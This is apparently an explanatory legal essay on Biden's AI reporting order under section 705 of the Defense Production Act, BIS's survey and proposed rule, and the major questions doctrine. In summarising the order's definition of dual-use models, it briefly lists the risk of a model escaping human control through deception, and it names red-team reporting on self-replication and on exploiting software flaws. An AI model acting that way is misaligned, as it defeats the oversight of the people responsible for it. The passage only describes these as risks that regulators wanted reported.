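# The Major Questions Doctrine, the End of Chevron Deference and AI Reporting under the Defense Production Act

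## What did the government ask AI developers to report, and under which law?

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Part of it directed the Commerce Department to require developers of very large AI models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (the Act), a 1950 law that lets the President direct and support private industry for national defense. Critics objected that Congress had never given a President such power over AI companies, while defenders saw an ordinary request for information under a broadly worded statute.

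This dispute is part of a larger one over how much US courts should let the executive branch do under old, general laws. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before they accept that the executive has a power of vast economic or political significance. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the 1984 rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administers. How the doctrine and the end of Chevron apply to the AI reports depends on what companies had to report and on the wording of the statute the government used to require it.

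### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and has since renewed it for limited periods. The Act originally had seven titles, or parts. The four covering requisitioning, price and wage controls, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate credit lapsed in 1953, according to Nicastro's (2024) testimony to Congress for the same research service.

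Three of the Act's titles remain in force. Title I lets the President prioritize government orders, compel companies to accept contracts, and allocate goods and services. Title III lets the President pay for new productive capacity through loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments. Title VII contains general provisions, including the Act's definitions, a power to block certain corporate transactions and a power to obtain information from businesses. Biden's officials used that last power, in section 705, on AI developers. They did not invoke Title I to make anyone build, sell or withhold a model.

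The government needed a provision like section 705 because an executive order is an instruction from the President to officials and by itself puts no duty on a private company. To impose one, the President needs a power from the Constitution or, far more often, from a statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defense-related industries, also needed legal authority. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that BIS can normally issue a regulation only if Congress has passed a law authorizing that kind of regulation. If section 705 did not cover AI safety tests, a company could lawfully have refused to answer the government's questions.

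### The AI reporting order

The reporting duty came from section 4.2(a) of Biden's order (the AI reporting order), which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose it (Federal Register, 2023). The stated purpose, which Biden tied to the Defense Production Act, was to keep "safe, reliable, and effective AI" available at all times, including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure.

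The reporting requirement covered companies that were developing, or demonstrating an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". It also covered anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, the kind of linked computers that developers use to train such models.

The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), archived by AGORA, defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data and worked across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting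 software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

Nobody can easily apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore supplied numbers, to hold until Commerce set technical conditions of its own:

- a model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (the elementary calculations a computer performs);
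- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations, a line a thousand times lower;
- a computing cluster in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their peak, so a reportable training run on such a machine would take longer.

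The owner of a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A developer had to report much more, and to do so "on an ongoing basis". It had to describe its current and planned training and the physical and cyber protections around that work. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which anyone needs to run a copy) and how the developer guarded them against theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously or reveal dangerous abilities, and any measures it had taken in response.

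The order based the tests on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory, but NIST had not yet written that guidance. Until it did, developers had to report any red-team testing they had done on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

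Section 4.2(a) set no safety standard, required no license, and gave no official the power to delay a release. A company whose model did badly on every red-team test would have met its duty by reporting the results. Biden used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for section 4.2(c), under which American cloud companies were to report on foreign customers who train large models.

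### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before Commerce's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models, as it later wrote in the Federal Register (2024). The survey was a single round of questions, with no further rounds scheduled. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had already named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose their work.

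The following Monday, the White House announced in a fact sheet, archived by the American Presidency Project, that it had used the Act to "compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar. Boak also noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard.

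Buchanan's remark fits the text of the order poorly, since the order set no standard to meet. The remark also described the reports as a check on consumer products, but the Act concerns national defense. When BIS wrote a regulation eight months later, it kept much closer to the statute's language.

### The proposed reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its proposed reporting rule on September 9, 2024, published it two days later and took public comments until October 11. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the January questionnaire as a "pilot survey". The rule would have made the reporting permanent.

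BIS presented the rule as an addition to its regulations on industrial-base surveys, the compulsory questionnaires it sends under section 705 about an industry's ability to support national defense. It planned to run the AI questions under the paperwork clearance it already held for those surveys. In the Federal Register, BIS justified the rule on military grounds. It wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models and would come to depend on more powerful ones. The government therefore needed to know whether American companies would have such models available, whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. It also needed to know what dangerous abilities developers had found, so that the defense industry could prepare for adversaries with the same tools.

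The duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", which included every citizen and permanent resident, every individual located in the United States and every organization formed under American law, including its foreign branches. But BIS estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all well-resourced technology firms. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

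BIS kept the reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. For computing clusters, it raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center. It left biological models to a separate survey.

The procedure had four steps.

1. Each quarter, a company that was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or that planned to do so within the next six months, would notify BIS by email. The dates were April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15.
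2. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer.
3. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to file a corrected version, and another 14 for each further correction.
4. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days, with the option of asking for more time.

If a company had reported before but had nothing further to report, it had to affirm this every quarter. It could stop only after seven consecutive affirmations.

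The email in the first step only gave notice, and companies were to provide the substantive information by answering BIS's questions. The questions had to cover the three subjects in Biden's order and a fourth that BIS added, "other information" on the safety and reliability of the models, or on activities or risks of concern to national security. In its explanation, BIS listed all four as requirements of section 4.2(a), but that section contains only the first three. The rule also provided that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so a company could not tell from the rule everything it would be asked, although it could tell when it would have to answer. Bullock, who otherwise thought the rule a dry and sensible procedural measure, called this power to gather information extremely broad and flexible. In its comment on the draft, OpenAI asked BIS to keep to standardized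 questions relevant to national security.

### One developer's reporting cycle

Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025 and an imaginary company, Alder, planned a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold for training runs. The run would last from September 1 to about October 20 and use machines rented from a cloud provider. The provider would file its own notice if it acquired a cluster above the threshold for clusters.

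Alder's first notice is due on April 15 and must include everything it plans up to October 15, so it includes the September training run. On April 22, BIS asks how Alder will protect the run from intruders, who will hold the finished weights, and what its red team found in earlier models. Alder answers by May 22. On May 30, BIS tells Alder that its answer on weights is incomplete, which gives Alder until June 13 to file again. On June 20, BIS asks what Alder meant by a phrase in its description of access controls, and the reply is due on June 27. The next quarterly notice is due on July 15. The run still hasn't started, so Alder must include it again, and BIS can send new questions.

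By the October 15 notice, training is nearly over. Alder sends its autumn answers to BIS in mid-November, then tests the finished model for dangerous abilities and puts it on sale in mid-December without asking permission, which the rule does not require. The notice of January 15, 2026 covers the quarter in which the run ended. BIS sends questions on January 22, and Alder has until February 21 to send the red-team results. By then customers have been using the model for two months, which is quite different from what Buchanan had described.

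If Alder then trains nothing else above the threshold, it sends its seven quarterly affirmations, from April 15, 2026 to October 15, 2027, and has nothing more to report until it plans another large run.

### Section 705 and its penalties

If Alder had refused to answer, the consequences would have come from the statute, since neither the President nor BIS can create a crime by regulation alone. Congress gave the President the authority that BIS used. The President delegated it to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and the department delegated it to BIS.

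Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information and require reports from "any person", as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence stating that this power includes gathering information for studies of the industrial base's ability to support national defense. The main question of statutory interpretation in the dispute is whether these words authorize a standing demand for red-team results.

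Section 705 also requires the President to issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a competent authority has defined the "scope and purpose" of the inquiry, and only where no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The first condition is in slight tension with questions that "may not be limited to" a list, although BIS could answer that it had stated its purpose at length.

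A person who willfully fails to do what section 705, or a regulation under it, requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford 10^26 operations, but the prison term would matter more to the executives who would decide whether to comply. A federal judge may also order a person to obey a subpoena and punish further refusal as contempt, and under section 706 the government may seek an injunction against a violation. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned that companies that failed to file could be compelled to produce the information, criminally prosecuted, or both.

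If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose its answers unless the President determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. An official who willfully violates this restriction faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses to report. BIS promised to treat everything it received under the AI rule as confidential.

### Revocation

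In October 2024 Bullock expected BIS to adopt some amended version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it. President Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and that day revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of other Biden orders through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). He also told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

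BIS never finalized the proposed reporting rule, so the quarterly notices never began, and the January 2024 survey remained the only compulsory collection BIS carried out under the AI reporting order. Trump's list of revoked orders did not include the 2012 order that delegates section 705 powers to the Commerce Department. Revoking an executive order also cannot change a statute, so the provision Biden had relied on did not change. No court had ruled on whether that provision covered the AI reports.

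## What is the major questions doctrine?

If a company had challenged the AI reports in court, a judge would have had to decide whether section 705 authorized them. Judges usually settle such questions by reading the statute's words in context and choosing the best interpretation. The major questions doctrine can lead them to reject a reading they would otherwise accept.

Under the doctrine, a court first asks whether the case is extraordinary, given the history, breadth, and economic and political significance of the power that the executive claims. If it is, the government must point to "clear congressional authorization", and a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. Otherwise, the court interprets the statute in the ordinary way. Chief Justice John Roberts set out this test in the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the first decision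 in which the Court used the doctrine's name.

### Tobacco, hotels and evictions

The Supreme Court applied the idea before the doctrine had a name. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued that its power over "drugs" and "devices" covered nicotine and cigarettes. The definitions could be read that way, but the FDA had to ensure that the products it regulated were safe, and it would have had to ban cigarettes because they cannot be made safe. Congress had also passed several separate tobacco laws that gave the FDA no role, and the FDA had denied for decades that it had the power to regulate tobacco. The Court concluded that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such significance "in so cryptic a fashion".

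In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not read "air pollutant" in a permit program to include greenhouse gases. Under that reading, millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings, would have needed permits for the first time. EPA could have avoided that result only by changing numbers that Congress had written into the statute. The Court wrote that it was skeptical when an agency claimed to find in an old law an "unheralded power" over much of the economy.

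In both cases the agency's reading also clashed with other parts of the statute, so the justices could reject it on ordinary grounds, without a special rule. The argument did not always succeed. The Congressional Research Service notes that in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court rejected EPA's own attempt to use the doctrine to disclaim authority over greenhouse gases.

The pandemic produced a harder case. In March 2020 Congress barred evictions for 120 days from homes with federal support. When that ban lapsed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed its own on rented homes nationwide. It relied on a 1944 law that lets health officials make the regulations they judge "necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states. A second sentence gives examples, including fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures"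 that in their judgment "may be necessary".

The majority in the Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) thought that the statute's examples confined the CDC to measures that attack a disease directly. A ban on evictions works only indirectly, since some evicted tenants might move to another state and some of those might be infected. Even if the text were ambiguous, the majority added, the scope of the claimed power would count against the CDC. It called the statute a "wafer-thin reed" for so much power. On the CDC's reading, the agency could perhaps have ordered free grocery deliveries to the sick or free internet for people working from home.

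Justice Stephen Breyer replied for the three dissenters that the CDC could already impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. He also pointed out that Congress had referred to the 1944 law when it extended the CDC's ban in December 2020. The majority drew the opposite conclusion because Congress had later let the ban lapse.

Section 705 likewise gives the President discretion to decide what information is "necessary or appropriate". Similar wording in the 1944 law did not help the CDC. The justices found no limit in that law except the CDC's own view of what was necessary, and they treated this as a reason for suspicion.

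### *NFIB v. OSHA*

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set workplace safety standards. OSHA can issue an emergency standard immediately if it finds that workers face a "grave danger" from physically harmful agents or "new hazards" and that the standard is necessary to protect them. In November 2021, OSHA used this power to make employers with at least 100 workers require each worker to be vaccinated against COVID-19 or take a weekly test.

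OSHA had a good case on the statute's wording alone, because the virus was new, could kill, and spread between colleagues. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the rule. A random draw then sent all the challenges to the Sixth Circuit, where a panel lifted the suspension by two votes to one, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*. The Supreme Court heard argument on January 7, 2022 and suspended the rule again six days later, by six votes to three. Because this was an emergency application, the justices decided only that OSHA would probably lose.

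The majority asked whether the 1970 Act "plainly authorizes" the mandate and held that it does not, because Congress gave OSHA power over occupational safety, not public health in general. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), the majority feared that OSHA could otherwise regulate "the hazards of daily life" simply because most Americans have jobs. The majority called COVID-19 a "universal risk" (OnLabor, *Today's News & Commentary*, 2022).

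This line depends on whether the danger comes from the work itself, not just on whether people face it at work, as they plainly did. Staff at a laboratory that studies the virus run a risk that other people do not, and the majority accepted that OSHA could regulate there, or in unusually cramped workplaces. An office clerk faces much the same virus at the office, at home and at a football game. A rule covering that clerk treats the workplace as a proxy for the whole country, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The OSHA Mandate Decision and the Sixth Circuit*. The majority also found it "telling" that OSHA had never adopted a broad public health regulation in its half century of existence.

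Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan dissented. They argued that Congress had written "grave danger" and "new hazards" into the statute without making an exception for dangers that people also face outside work. A columnist for the legal news site Above the Law made the same complaint more rudely, accusing the majority of inventing a requirement that injuries happen only on the job. The dissenters' best example was fire, because OSHA has long required emergency exits and safe wiring even though fires also happen outside workplaces. The majority answered that a worker cannot undo a vaccination at the end of the day. That distinguishes a vaccine from a fire exit, but it does less to explain why OSHA could not require the weekly test.

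### *West Virginia v. EPA*

Five months later the Court turned these ideas into a general test. Under section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act, EPA decides how far existing power plants must cut certain pollutants. It does this by identifying the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost and energy needs into account, and working out what plants could achieve with it. EPA had always based its limits on changes that would make a plant run more cleanly, such as fitting a scrubber.

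In the Clean Power Plan of 2015, EPA decided that the best system for reducing carbon dioxide emissions included moving electricity production from coal to gas, and from both to wind and solar. It set emission limits so low that no existing coal plant could have met them by improving its own equipment. To comply, a coal plant's owner could generate less electricity, invest in cleaner plants, or buy credits from cleaner producers. EPA projected that coal's share of US electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

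The plan never took effect. The Court suspended it in 2016, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. By 2022 the Biden administration did not intend to revive it, but it still defended EPA's power to issue such a rule. The justices decided the case by six votes to three.

Roberts called this a major question largely for three reasons, and lawyers have since applied his words for them to many other rules. First, the power was *unheralded*: in more than forty years, EPA had never based a section 111 limit on shifting production from one kind of plant to another. Roberts reasoned that when officials who would be alert to a power do not use it for decades, they probably do not have it.

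Section 111(d) was also *ancillary*, meaning it played a minor, supporting part in the statute. Congress wrote it to fill gaps left by two larger programs, and EPA had used it for only four pollutants. Roberts thought Congress was unlikely to have put authority over the nation's energy supply in such a minor provision.

The change was *transformative* because it altered the kind of power EPA held as well as the amount. Under the old approach, EPA could require nothing more of a plant that already ran as cleanly as it could, but the new one let EPA decide how much coal the country should burn and perhaps force coal plants to stop generating altogether. The government replied that EPA had to keep costs reasonable and the grid reliable. Roberts took this as proof of how much was at stake, since EPA alone would decide how high energy prices could go.

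He added that Congress had repeatedly rejected bills to create a similar trading scheme for carbon, and that EPA had admitted, when it asked for funding, that forecasting the grid required expertise it had not traditionally needed.

At the second step, the government had only the word "system" to rely on. Roberts granted that shifting production fits a dictionary definition of a system, but he said that almost anything does and called the word, without its context, "an empty vessel". The government pointed out that Congress had used "system" for a trading scheme in the Act's acid rain program. Roberts answered that Congress had set the limit in that program and companies traded to meet it, while under section 111 EPA would choose the limit itself. He declined to say whether EPA could ever look beyond the individual plant.

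Kagan's dissent disputes nearly every step of the majority's argument. She argued that Congress chose a word that was broad but not vague so that EPA could deal with problems nobody had foreseen. In 1977 Congress had limited EPA to "technological" systems for new plants but not for existing ones. Section 111(d) is a backstop but not a minor provision, since it exists to make sure that no dangerous pollutant escapes control. The plan was not wholly new, because EPA had approved emissions trading under the same section for mercury in 2005. The plan also did not prove large, because the industry met its national target without it, mainly by the same shift away from coal.

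Kagan has the stronger argument about the word "system", and Roberts hardly disputes it as a matter of definition. He wrote that the agencies in all the earlier cases also had a "colorable textual basis", meaning a reading with some support in the words. The first step therefore decided the case, because once the majority had found the question major, EPA needed more than a good argument about the text.

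### *Biden v. Nebraska*

The HEROES Act of 2003 authorizes the Secretary of Education to "waive or modify" the rules of federal student-loan programs during a war or national emergency. Biden's Secretary tried to use it to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most borrowers, and up to $20,000 for those who had received grants for low-income students. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), six justices held that the Act did not authorize the cancellation.

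Roberts read each verb narrowly. He wrote that to "modify" a rule is to adjust it modestly, and that the Secretary had instead created a new program. To "waive" a rule is to lift a particular requirement, as earlier Secretaries had done with paperwork. Existing law allowed cancellation in a few situations, such as a borrower's death or disability. The Secretary had added a far broader one, and Roberts did not think he could justify it by combining the two powers when neither was enough alone.

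Kagan again dissented. According to Frost Brown Todd's *Student Loan Relief Denied in 6-3 Decision by the Supreme Court*, she found sufficient authority in the words "waive or modify any statutory or regulatory provision". She read the two verbs together as a power to replace old terms with new ones.

It is hard to tell how much the doctrine contributed to this result. Roberts wrote that the Secretary lost under the ordinary tools of interpretation, "let alone" under a requirement of clear authorization. But in a footnote quoted in Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine*, the majority called the doctrine one of "multiple grounds" for its conclusion. The case did widen the doctrine's reach. The government had argued that it should apply only when an agency regulates people, not when it gives them a benefit, but the majority saw no reason for that distinction.

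### The signs of a major question

No opinion contains an official checklist. Between them, the cases yield these signs:

- The power affects a large part of the economy or a great many people.
- It would settle a matter of intense political debate, especially one on which Congress has considered bills and rejected them.
- Officials have never used the statute in this way, although it is decades old.
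- The provision is a minor one, or Congress wrote it with a different problem in mind.
- The power would change the kind of authority the agency has.
- The subject lies outside the agency's expertise, as housing does for the CDC.
- The agency is entering a field that the states usually govern, such as relations between landlord and tenant.
- The government's reading has no obvious stopping point.

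Smaller facts can help support a finding that a question is major. In the eviction case, the majority mentioned criminal penalties of up to a $250,000 fine and a year in jail. An administration's publicity can also become evidence against it. In *West Virginia*, both Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted a White House fact sheet that promised an "aggressive transformation" of the energy industry.

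The Court has set no dollar threshold. The figures in the cases do not even measure the same thing.

| Measure under challenge | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction ban | nearly $50 billion | rental aid from Congress, as a proxy for the ban's economic impact |
| Vaccine-or-test rule | about 84 million | workers covered |
| Clean Power Plan | at least $1 trillion by 2040 | projected loss of national output |
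| Student-loan cancellation | $469 billion to $519 billion | cost to taxpayers, in an estimate from the Wharton School |

These are also gross figures. In *West Virginia*, Kagan objected that the trillion dollars came to a few tenths of one percent of output, and that EPA had expected $32 billion to $54 billion in benefits by 2030 against costs of $5 billion to $8 billion. The majority did not subtract the benefits, which makes sense if the first step is about how much power an agency claims rather than whether it would use that power well.

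An agency action that costs little can still raise a major question, at least on Gorsuch's account. He counts *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) as a major questions case. The Attorney General had tried to stop doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide in a state that allowed it. Few people would have felt any economic effect, but the country was deeply divided over the practice.

### Three views of the doctrine's basis

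Roberts wrote in *West Virginia* that the doctrine rests on "separation of powers principles and a practical understanding of legislative intent". The justices who joined him have since disagreed about which of these two reasons justifies the doctrine.

Gorsuch bases the doctrine on the separation of powers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, and in his view the framers deliberately made legislating difficult. Two houses and the President must normally agree, which forces compromise, protects minorities and keeps the law fairly stable. If officials could find sweeping powers in old statutes, major policies could change with every new administration. Courts already use clear-statement rules to guard other constitutional principles. For example, they will not read a statute as punishing past conduct, or as exposing a state to lawsuits, unless Congress was explicit. Gorsuch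 considers the doctrine another such rule and traces it to an 1897 case about railroad rates. He accepts that a rule of this kind is stronger than a tie-breaker between two equally plausible readings.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who distrusts rules that lead a court away from a statute's best reading, defended the doctrine in her *Nebraska* concurrence as a common-sense way to read a statute in context. She imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel. The parent's words cover the trip, but hardly anyone would think the parent meant to allow it without some further sign, such as park tickets left on the counter. Barrett thinks a reasonable reader likewise expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. On this view, Congress need not authorize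 an agency's action explicitly, because context can supply the authorization.

Shugerman (2023) called her account "counter-persuasive" and thought that Roberts's reasoning rested on the purposes of Congress, not on the text. Postell (2024) reports that opponents of the doctrine also say nobody has shown that Congress makes major delegations only in clear terms. If Congress often makes them in broad terms, a well-informed reader would not be surprised to find a broad one. This objection is weaker against Gorsuch's rule, which protects the Constitution whatever Congress usually does.

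Kagan objects that the doctrine departs from the text. She agrees that courts should read statutes with common sense, and she accepts most of the earlier cases on that basis. In each, she argues, the agency had acted outside its field and its reading had also conflicted with the rest of the statute. She reads *Brown & Williamson* as explaining only why the FDA should not receive Chevron deference. In *West Virginia* she saw no cause for suspicion, because EPA was acting within its expertise and its reading did not conflict with the rest of the statute. She called doctrines of this kind "get-out-of-text-free cards". Congress delegates in general terms, she wrote, because its members know that they cannot predict the future or master every technical subject. Gorsuch replied that Kagan and her fellow dissenters had often applied clear-statement rules themselves.

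Suppose a statute's words, read in the usual way, favor the government somewhat but not decisively. Under Gorsuch's view, the government loses if the question is major. Under Barrett's, it wins if its reading is still the best one after the judge considers how Congress usually behaves. Under Kagan's, it probably wins unless the agency is acting outside its field or the reading disrupts the rest of the statute. The justices have not resolved this disagreement. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court's tariff decision, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The law professor Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, judged that Barrett's support for it had become "nominal at best".

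### How vague are "major" and "clear"?

Many scholars complain that the Court has defined neither of the words on which the test depends. Even Capozzi, who supports the doctrine, writes in *Biden v. Nebraska and the Continued Refinement of the Major Questions Doctrine* that the tests for both words are still developing. Kagan complained in *West Virginia* that judges would now find extraordinary cases by consulting "some panoply of factors". The Court has not said how many factors are enough or how to weigh them. An agency drafting a rule therefore cannot be sure which test it will face, and a judge who dislikes the rule has latitude to call it major. Levin's *The Major Questions Doctrine: Unfounded, Unbounded, and Confounded* argues that the Court's reasons for the doctrine fail even on their own terms.

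Gorsuch concedes that people can disagree about which subjects are important, but he answers that courts have long experience with clear-statement rules and that past cases give a good deal of guidance. To decide whether a question is major, he considers political significance, economic reach and intrusion on the states. To decide whether the statute is clear, he considers the provision's place in it, the provision's age and original focus, how officials have read it before, and whether the task suits the agency.

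His sorting differs from that of Roberts, who counted novelty and the provision's minor role as reasons to call the question major. The difference matters when officials have used a power for years and then apply it to a new subject. A long record of similar use may keep the case out of the doctrine if novelty helps determine whether the question is major, but it only helps the government show that its authority is clear if novelty is considered at the second step.

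Another reply is that the test is narrower than it looks. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the think tank Policy Integrity cited an article by Natasha Brunstein and Donald Goodson, who read *West Virginia* as requiring both that the power be unheralded and that it transform the agency's authority. On their reading, a costly or controversial rule is not major if it resembles what the agency has done before. That would give agencies and judges a definite test. Gorsuch, by contrast, treats each sign on his list as a possible trigger and says there may be more. Roberts did not say that both of Brunstein and Goodson's conditions are necessary, so a lower court could follow either approach and cite *West Virginia* for it.

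## Was the demand for AI test results new to the Act?

In *West Virginia*, Roberts counted it against EPA that the power it claimed was unheralded, and critics made the same objection to the AI reports. Officials had used section 705 to question companies for decades, so the critics are wrong to say that the Biden administration found a power in a then 73-year-old law that no earlier President had noticed. They have a better case if they claim only that section 705 had never been used to make companies report every quarter on the dangers of their own products. Even the reports' defenders cite no earlier example of that.

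### The hearing of March 2024

A House subcommittee discussed the charge at length on March 21, 2024 (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general wrote that the Act allows the government to promote production, "not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies".

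Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors new technology, argued that the Act did not authorize the reports. He said that the country led the world in supplying AI and so faced no shortage, that reports would not increase production, and that the President could not use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was then considering 28 AI bills. When a member asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, he said documents full of sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information. He agreed that the government had used the Act for many technologies, but said it had always done so to secure supply and never for a "regulatory purpose". He called the AI reports "a very unprecedented use of the DPA".

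Two other witnesses made similar arguments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said Biden had turned a law meant to encourage production into one that would curtail it. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming". She was mistaken, because section 4.2(a) required them only to report results. In written testimony quoted by The Washington Times (2024), she added that the administration had rushed to regulate without a distinct delegation of power from Congress.

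The Democrats' only witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, called the order "preparation" rather than overreach. She said that the administration had invoked the Act because Congress had not legislated, and that the problem would go away if it did. Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat, argued that when one branch fails to act, the others almost have to fill the vacuum. He said the sitting Congress had passed 31 laws, half of which named post offices.

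That complaint about Congress may be fair, but it is a poor legal defense, because under the major questions doctrine Congress's failure to pass a bill tends to count against an agency that claims the power anyway. Turner Lee came closer to addressing the statute when she said that the Act had pushed the country to keep up with China. But neither she nor Connolly discussed the wording of section 705 or mentioned the surveys that BIS had been sending out under it.

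BIS had a survey program for collecting information from companies under the Defense Production Act. But when Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production, Thierer and Chilson both said they knew of no earlier case, although Chilson had heard about the requests to AI developers.

### Decades of surveys

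Two and a half years before Biden's order, Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, described that program in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper mentions BIS studies of rare earth elements, the C-17 military transport aircraft, underwater acoustics and satellite imagery. BIS begins a study when another government agency asks for one. Its questionnaires cover research, suppliers, manufacturing processes, customers, business strategy and finances, and may also cover how a company protects its data. BIS received two comments when it put its current survey regulations out for public comment in 2015.

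This record also undercuts much of the criticism of the AI reports by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group. In *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, a letter to Congress for the foundation, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024) called the provision that Biden had probably relied on "rarely used but very coercive". It is coercive, but BIS uses it regularly. In *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (Americans for Prosperity, 2024), which announced a suit for government records, the group objected that Biden was claiming a "novel authority" to demand reports even from developers with no government contract. But section 705 applies to "any person", and an industry survey would be of little use if it left out every company that did not sell to the government.

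The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) also treated the Act as an emergency law. In October 2024 it asked BIS to withdraw the proposed reporting rule, arguing that AI is not an emergency and that the Biden administration had already misused the Act for purposes unrelated to defense. Mace had made the related point at the hearing that a power justified by AI would have "no logical sunset" because AI is not going away.

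The lack of an emergency is the weakest of the novelty arguments. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and the government does not declare one before a study of underwater acoustics. Even Mehra (2025), a critic of the AI reports, quotes the Act's aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency" in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

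One presidential statement does support the critics. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that section 705 could, in peacetime, "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses, as Baker recounts. Bush was objecting to surveys in general, so his warning would apply to the C-17 study as much as to the AI reports. It also suggests he thought section 705 covered such surveys. Eleven years later, Congress amended the section to mention industrial-base studies explicitly.

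### The AI assessment of 1994

The Commerce Department had studied the AI industry before, in a 1994 assessment that Bullock and Baker both mention. At first, the assessment seems to fully rebut the claim that the demand for AI test results was new. The department released it that August, according to *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995). The Bureau of Export Administration, renamed BIS in 2002, was responsible for it.

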